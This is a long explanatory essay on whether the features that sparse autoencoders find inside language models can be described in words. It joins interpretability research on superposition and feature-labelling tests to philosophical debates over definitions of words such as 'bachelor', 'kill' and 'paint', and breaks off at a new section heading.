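# Can the features inside AI models be described in basic words?

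## What a feature is, and what it would mean to describe one in words

Interpretability researchers study how AI models work internally. Much of their work consists of finding patterns in a model's internal numbers, called features, and giving each a short description, such as "plural nouns" or "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". Nobody has shown that every feature has such a description. Linguists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether the meanings of ordinary words can be built up from a small stock of simpler meanings. A similar question applies to features, some of which may represent things that have never had a word.

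### Activations and features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, usually several thousand, called an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains that a model takes in and produces words, but people cannot easily decode the lists of numbers in between.

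A list of numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Researchers usually assume that the things a model represents correspond to directions in this space. The classic evidence comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if there were a direction for gender. If several features are present at once, the activation is roughly the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

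The definition of a feature is less settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" would qualify. It could be a property that humans understand. Or it could be a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a single neuron, one entry of the list. They mostly used the third definition. They worried that the second would exclude, for example, a chemical structure that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might discover and that people would not understand at first. The second definition also settles in advance whether humans can understand features. A more neutral usage counts a direction (or a unit that reads one) as a feature if it seems to stand for something the model represents, whether or not anyone can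 say what.

Models appear to have far more features than dimensions. This is superposition, and it sounds impossible until one works through a small case. Suppose a tiny model has activations of only three numbers, and four properties of a text are relevant to its task. Give each property a direction:

- French: (1, 1, 1)
- cooking: (1, −1, −1)
- question: (−1, 1, −1)
- verse: (−1, −1, 1)

These point to the corners of a tetrahedron, which is as far apart as four directions in three dimensions can get. A French recipe produces the sum of the first two, (2, 0, 0). To read a feature back, we multiply this activation entry by entry with the feature's direction, add up the results and divide by three. This gives 2/3 for French and cooking, and −2/3 for question and verse. Setting negative values to zero correctly leaves only French and cooking, but each is 2/3 when it should be 1. This error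 is called interference, and it arises because the directions are not at right angles to each other. A single number in the activation doesn't identify a feature either, since the first number is positive for both French prose and English recipes. A neuron that responds to unrelated things like this is called "polysemantic".

The trick works only if few features are present at a time. The four directions add up to zero, so a text with all four properties gives (0, 0, 0), the same as a text with none. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) make the same point by representing mixtures of three colours in two dimensions. A dark red and a salmon pink get the same vector, but if each mixture uses at most two of the three colours, each vector matches only one mixture. The researchers also prove that in larger spaces with well-spread directions,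 a one-step readout much like the one above almost always recovers exactly which features are present, provided their expected number is below roughly d/log n (for n features in d dimensions).

Small networks learn such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained one to store five features in two dimensions. When features were often present together, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

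### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In the toy example the directions were given. In a real model nobody knows them, and the standard tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild the first one's activations from a few items of a large dictionary. For an activation $x$, its encoder computes a strength $f_i$ for every dictionary item, and its decoder adds up the items' directions $d_i$ in those strengths:

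$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\ e_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the vectors $e_i$ and $d_i$ and the offsets $c_i$ and $b$ so as to make the following quantity small, on average over many activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for every item in use, which pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. If an SAE with four items were trained on activations from the toy model, and most texts had only one of the four properties, it could reach a low total loss by adopting the four original directions.

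Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this at scale with Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current commercial model. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million items, of which about 65% were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Fewer than 300 items were active on an average token, and together these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. One of the live items was a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which also responded to pictures of the bridge, though the SAE was trained only on activations from text.

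The training objective includes nothing about words, meanings or human readers. Templeton and colleagues call it only a proxy for what they care about, and an SAE could do well on the proxy without achieving that goal. If the toy SAE has ten items instead of four, it can hold one for each property and one for each pair of properties. It can then rebuild any text with one or two properties perfectly, using a single item, but the item for French recipes has no visible connection to the one for French. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes the extreme case, in which a dictionary of unlimited size could rebuild everything with one active item each time without explaining anything.

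In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2026) uses an analogy to warn against reading too much into successful reconstruction. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be duplicates, and we could rebuild many words from a shared stock of them. But the columns would be parts of the printing, and we would learn nothing about meaning from them. Unlike the columns, SAE features often look meaningful. Grindrod examines how a small model represents the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. Four features account for nearly all of the representation, and their labels are roughly: forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs to do with the body. All four are intelligible, but the "grow" feature carries most of the meaning,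 so this is hardly an analysis of growing into simpler ideas.

The labels come from a separate step after training, in which a person or another language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes down what they seem to have in common. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats a feature description as a hypothesis.

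People rely heavily on these hypotheses because no one can inspect millions of features by hand. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers SAEs for the Qwen models, recommends descriptions as a quick way to find features worth strengthening or weakening. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) applies the same idea to an image model, letting users search the explanations for a concept and get back the matching features. Someone who wants to monitor a model for deception would start by looking for features with "deception" in the label. If the right feature has a bad label, or no adequate label exists, they will miss it. Audits have the same problem, and McCann (2026) points out in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* that work on auditing and on tracing a model's computations treats a label as if it referred to one definite thing.

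### Built from a list, written freely, or just named

"Describing a feature in words" can mean three rather different things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The most demanding kind of description uses a fixed vocabulary. Researchers choose a list of words or concepts in advance, along with rules for combining them, and build every description from these. Some early interpretability work did this in a simple way, testing parts of a model against a preselected set of concepts. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that such methods can miss anything the model represents that is not on the list. To say that fixed-vocabulary descriptions will always work is to make the strong claim that a list drawn up without looking at the features can describe all of them.

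A list of 100 words yields ten billion five-word strings, about 300 for each feature in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. That is enough combinations, but it is unclear whether any of them has the right meaning for a given feature.

A free-text description can be ordinary prose of any length, and it may use proper names, examples, comparisons and whatever else the reader already knows. Saying that a feature can be described this way is a weaker claim, because it requires only that some text convey what the feature is about, whether or not the words in that text can be broken down into simpler ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in this direction. It uses one model to turn a whole activation into text and another to turn the text back into an activation.

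A bare name refers to a feature without describing it. For example, 34M/31164353 is the bare name of Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature. To use the name, we only have to assume that it refers to a definite feature, which is true as long as everyone uses the same dictionary of features.

The bridge feature shows how a fixed-vocabulary description can fail while the other two succeed. Suppose the list contains "big", "long", "red", "water", "above" and "people", but no proper names. We can say that the feature is about a big, long, red thing above water on which people go from one side to the other, but this fits other red bridges equally well. Free text can name "the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco", and anyone with access to the dictionary can look up the feature by its number. Adding "Golden Gate Bridge" to the list would fix this case, but if we add an entry for every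 hard case, the list becomes a catalogue of features and we have given up the claim that they are built from something more basic.

### Three tests of a description

Whether a description succeeds depends on the test used. It passes the identification test if it distinguishes this feature (or this activation) from others, the firing test if it predicts which inputs activate the feature, and the effect test if it predicts what changes when someone strengthens or removes the feature.

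An invented example is feature 4117, which is active whenever a text mentions a late train. Strengthening it makes the model apologise. Feature 902 in the same dictionary is active on the same sentences, but strengthening it makes the model talk about refunds. No other feature is related to late trains or apologies.

| Description of 4117 | Identification | Firing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "late trains" | fails: fits 902 too | passes | fails: the model apologises, with no trains in sight |
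| "apologies" | passes | fails: inactive on "sorry I forgot your birthday" | passes |
| "feature 4117" | passes | predicts nothing | predicts nothing |
| "active on late trains, makes the model apologise" | passes | passes | passes |

A description of a real feature does not always identify which feature it describes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model saw the texts that activate a feature and had to choose its description from ten, nine of which belonged to other features. It chose correctly 79.9% of the time, against 10% for guessing. That is a good score, but how much it means depends on how similar the other nine are. McCann looked at 722 features that human experts had labelled and found only 235 distinct labels, with "plural nouns" attached to 101 features. On average, a label narrowed the field to about seven candidates. The 101 features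 are spread over 18 layers and two models, so adding the model and layer to the label would separate many of them. But that would not help with the five coffee features that *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes, which are all in one layer of one model. All five responded to word lists written to match each description, so the descriptions did not distinguish them.

In a common version of the firing test, from *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. This test is fairly easy to pass. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) points out that a label naming some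 content implies that the feature responds to that content however it is written, including in another language or script, so English sentences test only part of what the label implies.

For the effect test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues strengthen the feature, and separately two random others, and have the model continue some open-ended prompts each time. A judge model then picks the set of continuations that fits the description. Descriptions based on activating texts tended to do worse here than descriptions based on the feature's influence on output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives two examples from Google's Gemma 2 models that show why. One feature is active on the word "primary", but strengthening it does nothing sensible, and at high strength the model just repeats "school", as if continuing from "primary". Strengthening the other produces fluent sentences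 about hair, yet the words that most activate it are not about hair. Arad and colleagues found that features rarely score well on both input and output, so 4117 is less contrived than it looks. Input-like features were mostly in early layers and output-like ones in late layers.

A feature's effect can also depend on how much one strengthens it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in a small Qwen model labelled "AI self-disclaimer" after the texts that activate it most. Without intervention, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strengthening the feature made them less frequent, and at a middling strength the model took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. They saw a similar but cleaner switch in a Gemma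 model. A two-word label leaves out the strength, which a correct description of the effect would have to mention.

### Degrees of wordlessness

When people say that a feature "has no word", the mildest reading is that no single word exists for it. This is common and mostly unimportant, and it depends on the language. German, for example, has "übermorgen" where English needs "the day after tomorrow". Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active on sentences about business competition and promotes talk of war. English has no single word for that combination, but the phrase "war as a way of talking about business and social conflict, as in trade war or bidding war" describes it adequately.

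The problem is more serious if no phrase of reasonable length describes the feature. Suppose a feature is active on 400 surnames that share no property anyone can find. A complete list would pass the firing test, and every entry would be easy to understand, but no shorter description would work. What length is reasonable depends on the task. Someone searching through millions of features needs a handful of words, while someone deciding whether a single feature is dangerous might be willing to read five pages.

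The strongest claim is that a feature stands for nothing a human could grasp. Elhage and colleagues' AlphaFold example is weaker, since they said only that people might not understand the structure initially. Failing to find even a long description of a feature would not establish the strongest claim, because people grasp many things they cannot put into words. Most of us can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but could not write a description that would let a stranger do it. A feature might likewise be impossible to convey in text but learnable from a few hundred examples.

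## Defining "bachelor", "kill" and "paint": the attempt to break word meanings into parts

Long before anyone looked for features in AI models, linguists and philosophers tried to find a fixed set of semantic primitives, meanings that are not built from simpler ones, and to define every other word with them. A definition in this sense is a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for a word to apply. Some features seem to stand for exactly what an ordinary word stands for, so a feature that stands for painting can be defined only if "paint" can.

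*Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) uses the name "Classical Theory" for the idea that most concepts have definitions. The idea goes back to antiquity and faced no serious challenge until the 1950s in philosophy and the 1970s in psychology. It is appealing because the same definition can explain how people learn a concept, apply it and draw inferences from it. Suppose that "bachelor" means "unmarried adult man". A child could then learn the concept by putting the parts together, and an adult could decide whether Smith is a bachelor by checking each part. The definition would also explain why "Smith is a bachelor" guarantees that Smith is a man, while "Smith is a weightlifter" does not.

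### The entry for "bachelor"

The best-known attempt to make this precise came from two philosophers, Katz and Fodor (1963), in *The Structure of a Semantic Theory*. They wanted rules that someone could apply mechanically to a grammar and a dictionary, and that would yield the same readings of a sentence as a fluent speaker gets. In their dictionary, each sense of a word is a path through a tree. The path begins with the part of speech, runs through one or more semantic markers (in round brackets) and usually ends in a distinguisher (in square brackets). Their final entry for the noun "bachelor" has four paths:

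| Markers | Distinguisher |
|---|---|
| (Human) (Male) | [who has never married] |
| (Human) (Male) (Young) | [knight serving under the standard of another knight] |
| (Human) | [who has the first or lowest academic degree] |
| (Animal) (Male) (Young) | [fur seal when without a mate during the breeding time] |

Markers represent what is systematic in a language's vocabulary, while distinguishers represent what is peculiar to one word. If we erased the contrast between (Male) and (Female), "cow" and "bull" would become synonyms, as would "aunt" and "uncle" and every similar pair. If we erased the distinguisher about the fur seal, we would lose one sense of "bachelor" and little else. The word-vector arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen" relies on the same contrast between male and female.

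The rules for combining words can use only markers. In a first version of the entry, "young" was part of the distinguishers for the knight and the seal, so the rules allowed "The old bachelor finally died" to be about either an unmarried man or a young knight. Speakers do not take the sentence to be about a knight, so Katz and Fodor turned "young" into a marker, which allows the rules to exclude the knight when "bachelor" follows "old".

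This simple scheme explains several facts about meaning. A word is ambiguous if it has more than one path, and two words are fully synonymous if they share all their paths. A phrase like "silent paint" is odd because none of the paths for the two words can be combined. One statement entails another when its meaning contains the other's. Laurence and Margolis quote Katz's later analysis of "chair" into ten markers, including furniture, portable, and something with legs. Katz used it to explain why, if there is a chair in the room, there must be a piece of furniture in the room. By the same reasoning, there must also be something with legs in the room, which is false if the chair hangs from the ceiling.

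The right-hand column of the table presents a bigger difficulty. [who has never married] is ordinary English, and Katz and Fodor acknowledge that their theory has no general account of what distinguishers contribute. In effect, an entry is a description in a fixed vocabulary with some free text at the end. (Human) and (Male) apply to about half of humanity, and only the free text separates bachelors from other men.

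Katz often compared the parts of meanings to the atoms of physics, and Begley has traced this comparison through Katz's career. Justifying it would require breaking up the distinguishers too, which the philosopher David Pitt partly does in *On Markerese*. His tree for "bachelor" has (organism) at the top, with (adult), (male) and (animal) below it, (human) below (animal), and (unmarried) below (human). The nesting shows that any organism can be an adult, but only a human can be unmarried. Pitt's entry is tidier than the original, but "unmarried" doesn't mean the same as "never married", since a divorced man is unmarried but has been married. So even for "bachelor", the standard example of a definable word, supporters of definitions disagree on the definition.

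### Lewis on Markerese

Lewis (1970), in *General Semantics*, had a more basic objection. Markers are symbols, so assigning them to an English sentence only translates it into another language, which he nicknamed Markerese. We can know the Markerese translation of a sentence without knowing what would make the sentence true. He remarked that translation into Latin might do as well. Markerese looks more informative than Latin only because we read "(Male)" as the English word "male". Lewis thought that a theory of meaning must connect symbols with the world. On his account, the core of a sentence's meaning is a function that takes a possible state of the world, a time, a place, a speaker and so on, and returns "true" or "false".

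Pitt answers that Katz never offered markers as an interpretation. Markers make the structure of a meaning explicit, much as a logical formula does for an argument, and both need interpreting. He dismisses the demand for truth conditions as a statement of preference. This is a fair defence of Katz, but it means that a string of markers can't tell anyone what a word is about unless they already understand the markers. Feature labels are in English, so their readers do understand them. Describing a feature as a sum of other features, each known only by its number, would have the same problem as Markerese.

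### "Kill" and "cause to die"

Among verbs, the usual example was "kill", which some linguists of the 1960s derived from "cause to die". By 1970 Fodor had turned against this kind of analysis, and in *Three Reasons for Not Deriving "Kill" from "Cause to Die"* he pointed to sentences in which verbs like this behave differently from their supposed definitions:

- "Floyd caused the glass to melt on Sunday by heating it on Saturday" is fine. "Floyd melted the glass on Sunday by heating it on Saturday" is not.
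- "John caused Bill to die by swallowing his tongue" can mean that Bill swallowed his own tongue. "John killed Bill by swallowing his tongue" can only mean, absurdly, that John did the swallowing.
- "John caused Mary to die, and it surprised me that she did so" is fine. With "killed Mary" in place of "caused Mary to die", it is not.

If "kill" contained a hidden "die" with the victim as its subject, the sentences in each pair should behave alike.

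The linguist Heidi Harley, in *Lexical decomposition in modern syntactic theory*, replies that Fodor refuted the wrong decomposition. In her alternative, such verbs contain a resulting state rather than an event, so "kill" means "make dead". Phrases with "make" and an adjective show the same restrictions as Fodor's verbs. In "Mary made John sick by eating too much", only Mary can have eaten too much. "John made Mary happy and it surprised me that she did so" is also unacceptable. Harley explains the Saturday-and-Sunday contrast by the number of tenses. "Caused to melt" has two clauses, each with its own time, whereas "melted" has only one.

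She also has positive evidence that verbs have hidden parts. "John opened the door again" can mean that John had opened the door before, or only that the door had been open before and he returned it to that state. The second reading is easy to explain if the meaning of the verb "open" includes the state of being open, because "again" can then apply to that state alone. In some languages the parts are visible. Persian has only 80 to 100 simple verbs and forms the rest by combining words. Its verb for spreading, as a stain does, is literally "wide becoming", and its verb for spreading something is "wide making".

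This is good evidence that many verbs have parts, but it is little evidence for semantic primitives. Removing the hidden "make" from the verb "open" leaves the root "open", which is still unanalysed. Harley herself thinks that syntactic decomposition only moves the problem from words to roots, and that Fodor's argument against breaking up the roots still holds. Phrases can also have parts without getting their meaning from them. In Persian, the phrase for taking a nap is literally "long pulling", and one for stealing is "up pulling". Even the analysis of "kill" is uncertain. In a 2004 teaching handout, *Fodor & decomposition*, Harley suspected that "melt" contains an end state but "kill" does not. She added that if the hidden CAUSE does not mean what "cause" means, someone needs to say what it does mean.

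The linguist Ray Jackendoff deliberately decomposed word meanings only in part. He analysed verbs with a small set of functions such as CAUSE, GO and BE, and left much of the rest to a spatial format closer to a mental model than to words. He thought it would be silly to distinguish geese from ducks by a marker for long necks, when we know the difference by how they look. The linguists Hale and Keyser went further. They derived "saddle a horse" from something like "put a saddle on a horse", partly because they thought it explained why certain conceivable verbs do not exist. *Impossible Words?* rejects that form of argument, regardless of which account of decomposition is right.

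Grindrod's example of "growing" from *Moby-Dick* came apart in a similar way, with "grow" left whole.

### Three definitions of "paint"

The linguistics blog post *Fodor on concepts* (2013) observes that Fodor nearly always argued against definitions in the same way. Someone proposed a definition, and he showed that it did not work. His most entertaining example is the verb "paint", from the 1981 essay *The Present Status of the Innateness Controversy*.

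The verb "paint" is hard to define, and each of three successively stricter definitions has a counterexample. The first is that to paint something is to cover it with paint. But when a paint factory explodes and covers the neighbourhood with paint, it has not painted the neighbourhood. The second definition requires an agent to do the covering. Michelangelo was an agent and covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but he painted a picture on the ceiling, not the ceiling itself. The third adds that the agent's primary intention must be to get the surface covered with paint. That excludes Michelangelo's work on the ceiling, but it still includes dipping his brush. He intended to cover the brush's tip with paint and succeeded, yet he was not painting his brush.

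Requiring the paint to stay on as a lasting coat would exclude the brush, but it would also exclude a stage wall that someone paints white for one evening and strips the next morning. Fodor's examples refute particular definitions but don't rule out a better one. Still, these definitions failed even though they could use any word in English, including the noun "paint". The repairs also relied on ideas such as "agent" and "primary intention", which are hardly simpler than painting. Laurence and Margolis find the same problem in the philosopher John Locke's sketch of a definition of "lie", which needs the ideas of a speaker and of affirming something.

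Philosophers have done no better with the concepts they care about most. For a long time the standard definition of knowledge was "justified true belief". Laurence and Margolis retell one of many counterexamples. Henry turns on the television, sees John McEnroe beat Jimmy Connors in the Wimbledon final, and concludes that McEnroe has won this year's final. The broadcast is a recording of last year's match, but McEnroe has just beaten Connors in this year's final too. Henry's belief is true and he has good reason for it, yet most people would deny that he knows McEnroe won this year.

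Some words do have explicit definitions, such as "rectangle" and many words for relatives. But Putnam (1970), in *Is Semantics Possible?*, thought "bachelor" was unusual among general names in having one. According to Cain's *50,000 Innate Concepts*, Fodor had come to the same view by 1981.

### Games, fruit and odd numbers

Ludwig Wittgenstein had already suggested a reason for these failures in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asked what board games, card games, ball games and Olympic games have in common. Many games are competitive or call for skill, but patience is not competitive and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any skill. He found a network of overlapping similarities, like the build, eyes and gait that recur among members of a family without all of them sharing any one trait. If he was right, it is a mistake to look for the definition of "game". The philosopher Bernard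 Suits still offered one in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game, in brief, as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. His definition works better than Wittgenstein's readers might have expected, but it is hard to say what obstacle a child is trying to overcome in ring-a-ring-a-roses.

The psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis measured family resemblance in 1975. They asked people to list the attributes of twenty members of each of six categories, including fruit, furniture and vehicles. Almost no attribute was listed for all twenty members of a category. The more attributes a member shared with the rest of its category, the more typical other people rated it. Many psychologists concluded that people's concept of "fruit" is a prototype, a collection of features that fruits tend to have, and that some things match it more closely than others.

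Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What Some Concepts Might Not Be*, showed that typicality ratings cannot establish that a word lacks a definition. They asked people to rate examples of words with undisputed definitions. On a scale where 1 meant the best possible example, people gave 3 an average of 1.6 as an odd number and 447 an average of 3.7, even though they agreed that a number is either odd or not. So "fruit" might have a definition despite its typicality ratings, although the failure to find shared attributes still counts against it. The same caution applies to interpreting a feature's activations, because a feature could respond strongly to 3 and weakly to 447 and still represent oddness.

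The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* summarises Fodor's own objection to prototypes. The meaning of a phrase should follow from the meanings of its words, which is how we understand phrases we have never heard. A typical pet is something like a dog and a typical fish is something like a trout, but we cannot work out from these that a typical pet fish is something like a goldfish. Replacing definitions with prototypes therefore gives up a main advantage of parts, the ability to build new meanings from them.

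### Where meaning stops and fact begins

Even a definition without counterexamples may include facts that aren't part of the word's meaning. All whales are mammals, for example, but this could be part of the meaning of "whale" or only a fact about whales. A defender of definitions has to distinguish the two, because a definition is supposed to contain only the meaning. Philosophers call a sentence "analytic" if it is true by virtue of meaning alone, and W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that nobody had explained what this amounts to. We can say that "bachelors are unmarried" is analytic because "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms, and that synonyms are words we can exchange without affecting what is necessarily true. But if we explain this kind of necessity as truth by virtue of meaning, the explanation is circular.

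Quine also thought that evidence bears on our beliefs as a whole, so that we can keep any one of them by changing enough of the others. If so, we can't pick out the analytic ones as those we could keep whatever the evidence. Fodor turned this into a challenge, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. If two minds both infer "mammal" from "whale", one as a rule of meaning and the other as general knowledge, what else would be different about them?

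The standard reply, which Grice and Strawson made in 1956, is that people largely agree on which sentences are analytic, including sentences they have never seen. We would not believe someone who said that a neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, but we would not even understand someone who said that the three-year-old is an adult. Fodor answered that such judgements reflect only how central a belief is to everything else we think. *In defense of definitions* (Pitt 1999) adds that Katz used linguistics to limit the scope of Quine's arguments and that Quine conceded the point.

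This problem is acute for features. If a feature is active on whales, then the things that activate it are also mammals and live in water. The firing test cannot separate "whales" from "the largest living mammals" unless the test sentences include people who are wrong about whales. An SAE also doesn't show which of a feature's regularities are its meaning and which are side effects.

### The experiments

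If "bachelor" has hidden parts, people might have to unpack them to understand the word, and this should affect their behaviour. In 1975 Janet Fodor, Jerry Fodor and Merrill Garrett tested this using negation, which makes sentences harder to understand and is part of the usual definition of "bachelor". They gave people inferences like "if practically all the men here are bachelors, few of them have wives" and measured how long people took to judge whether they were correct. Other versions replaced "bachelor" with "not married" or "unmarried". "Not married" was the hardest and "bachelor" was the easiest. "Unmarried" was in between, as were verbs with a negative sense such as "doubt" and "deny". The researchers concluded that people do not break "bachelor" down into a phrase containing "not".

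Gonsalves (1990), in *The Representation of Word Meaning*, showed that Katz's later theory can produce the same order. Denying a set of conditions means saying that at least one of them fails, so a negation that covers more markers leaves more alternatives to consider. In Gonsalves's trees, the negation covers five markers for "not married", three for "unmarried" and one for "bachelor". But the difference between "unmarried" and "bachelor" comes from how Gonsalves draws their trees. The tree for "unmarried" negates a chain of three markers, for a state that is social and consists in having a spouse, while the tree for "bachelor" negates the single marker (HAS_WIFE). If both trees used the same chain, the predicted difference would disappear.

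A simpler explanation could also reconcile the result with definitions. People may retrieve the meaning of a familiar word as a whole and break it into parts only when they need to, whereas they have to assemble the meaning of "not married" each time. On that view, a word's meaning can have parts without taking extra effort to understand, and reaction times of this kind will not reveal them.

The second major experiment, which Pitt describes, tested "kill" and appeared in *Against definitions* (Fodor, Garrett and colleagues, 1980). In "John hit Mary", John and Mary are subject and object of the same verb. But if "John killed Mary" means "John caused Mary to die", Mary is the subject of a separate, hidden clause, so John and Mary should seem less closely related. The researchers asked people to rate how closely pairs of words in a sentence were related. They first confirmed that the ratings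 differed between sentences whose meanings differ in structure for other reasons, such as "John wanted an apple" and "John ate an apple". They then compared sentences with verbs like "kill" to sentences with verbs like "hit" and found no difference in the ratings.

Pitt objects that a negative result is informative only if the method could have detected what it was looking for. The researchers had shown that the method detects structural differences that do not come from definitions, but nobody knew whether it also detects those that do. They could not check this on "kill" without assuming the answer. The objection is sound, so the experiment is inconclusive.

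Other psychologists questioned whether the ratings measure structure. According to Gonsalves, George Gergely and Thomas Bever (1986) found that people rate the woman and the man as more closely related in "The woman persuaded the man to leave" than in "The woman expected the man to leave". Fodor and colleagues had found the same and explained it by syntax. Gergely and Bever showed that the syntactic explanation fails for other sentences and proposed one based on meaning: persuading someone changes what they intend. If ratings go up when one person affects another, "kill" could raise them enough to hide any effect of a concealed clause.

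Dedre Gentner (1981) disputed the assumption that more complex meanings must be harder to handle. She had people read simple sentences with verbs like "gave", "sent" and "sold", and later gave them the subject and asked for the object. Recall was best with "sold", although "gave", the simplest verb, should have been easiest if complexity only used up memory. Selling involves two transfers, goods one way and money the other, so it links the people in the sentence more closely. Gonsalves counts five places in the meaning of "sold" that the subject and object have to fill, against three each for "gave" and "sent". But everyone knows how sales work, and this knowledge could connect buyer and seller in memory even if the meaning of "sell" had no parts. The experiment therefore has the same problem Quine raised, because it does not separate what a word means from what people know about the thing.

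The best later evidence that word meanings have parts comes from Gail McKoon and Talke Macfarland's *Event Templates in the Lexical Representations of Verbs* (2002). They compared verbs for changes with an outside cause, such as "break", with verbs for changes that come from within, such as "bloom". People took longer to process the "break" verbs, as one would expect if their meanings include a cause as well as a change. This supports the kind of parts Harley and Jackendoff believe in. But "break", "melt" and "open" share a cause-and-change template, so the result doesn't settle whether the differences between them can also be divided into parts.

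The experiments don't settle much. The counterexamples are better evidence that most words lack definitions, and the sentences with "again" are better evidence that some verbs still have parts.

### Word meanings as atoms

Fodor concluded that nearly all the concepts that single words express are atoms. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that the concept DOG means dog because of a lawlike connection between dogs and a symbol in the mind. A fox at dusk may also trigger the symbol, but only because dogs do, and dogs would trigger it even if foxes did not. Having the concept requires no particular belief about dogs, which explains how people can hold bizarre views about something and still be talking about it. A notorious problem with the view is that if we do not assemble concepts from parts, it is unclear how we learn them, and Fodor argued that they are innate.

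Pitt points out another problem with denying that word meanings have parts. Anyone can see that "father" and "male parent" mean the same, that "male father" is redundant, and that "Bob is a father" implies "Bob is male". A meaning built from "male" and "parent" explains all three facts, which would otherwise each have to be accepted without explanation. This is a strong argument that the meanings of kinship terms have parts, but a weaker one for "paint", which has no similar set of facts to explain.

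The computer scientist Yorick Wilks, in *The "Fodor"-FODOR fallacy bites back*, complained that atomism yields an empty dictionary. Its entry for "dog" would give the meaning as DOG. If the name of the atom is arbitrary, we could just as well write G00971, which would teach nobody anything. The entry seems informative only because we read DOG as an English word. One could answer for Fodor that he was explaining what it is for a symbol to have a meaning, not trying to help anyone look words up. But people write feature descriptions so that others can look features up, and for that purpose a bare name like 34M/31164353 is no better than G00971.

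### From words to features

Fodor's picture fits features fairly well. Nothing in the numbers that make up a feature's direction looks like a definition, and researchers judge what the feature stands for mainly by what activates it. His argument also seems to apply to features. Most ordinary words can't be defined, even using all of English, and some features stand for the same things as those words, so no small set of primitives can define every feature. But people who can't define "paint" still use it to talk about painting, so it can also name a feature that stands for painting.

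The premise about words is likely but unproven, and it does not imply that their meanings have no parts. Pitt calls a word "primitive" if it has no definition and "simple" if its meaning has no structure, and he argues that a word can be primitive without being simple. (His "primitive" differs from a semantic primitive, which has no simpler meanings inside it.) His example is colour words. Whatever is blue is coloured, so being coloured is arguably part of what "blue" means, but nothing except "blue" itself can be added to "coloured" to define "blue". A small stock of parts might therefore recur in thousands of words without defining them. The description "a colour" would be correct for a feature that stands for blue, and it would predict that the feature is inactive where no colour is involved. It would fail the identification test because it also fits green and red.

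A feature description can also be useful without being a definition. A definition has to hold in every conceivable case, whereas the tests for feature descriptions use ordinary text. Suppose that a feature is active on 1,000 sentences in a large sample, all about someone painting something, and that its description is "someone covers a surface with paint". If the description fits all 1,000 and wrongly fits 20 others, about dipped brushes and accidents, 98% of its predictions of activity are correct. Fodor's counterexamples would barely lower its accuracy, though they would matter to someone who relies on the description in unusual situations. The description still contains "paint", which nobody would put on a short list of primitives.

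A feature can be named without being defined only if there is a word that stands for the same thing as the feature. Kripke and Putnam developed theories of how words keep their reference without definitions. English speakers keep the word "paint" tied to painting, but no one keeps a feature tied to its label. A feature called "paint" might be active only for painting walls and fences, or for anything that involves a brush. The label would then be close but inaccurate, and only tests on new inputs would reveal the difference.

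Atomism makes a feature hardest to describe when no word exists for it. If all meanings were combinations of a shared stock of parts, we could always assemble a phrase for the feature, however clumsy. If the feature stands for something atomic, no combination of our words can define it, but we could still describe it. Wilks quotes a remark of Wittgenstein's about teaching someone the word "sepia" by pointing to a sample, which works if the learner already knows that "sepia" is a colour word. The words "a colour" would not be enough alone, and neither would the sample, which might equally illustrate a shape or a kind of paper. A description of a feature could likewise give a rough category in words and then a few of the inputs that activate it.

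## Paraphrasing every word in about sixty-five basic ones

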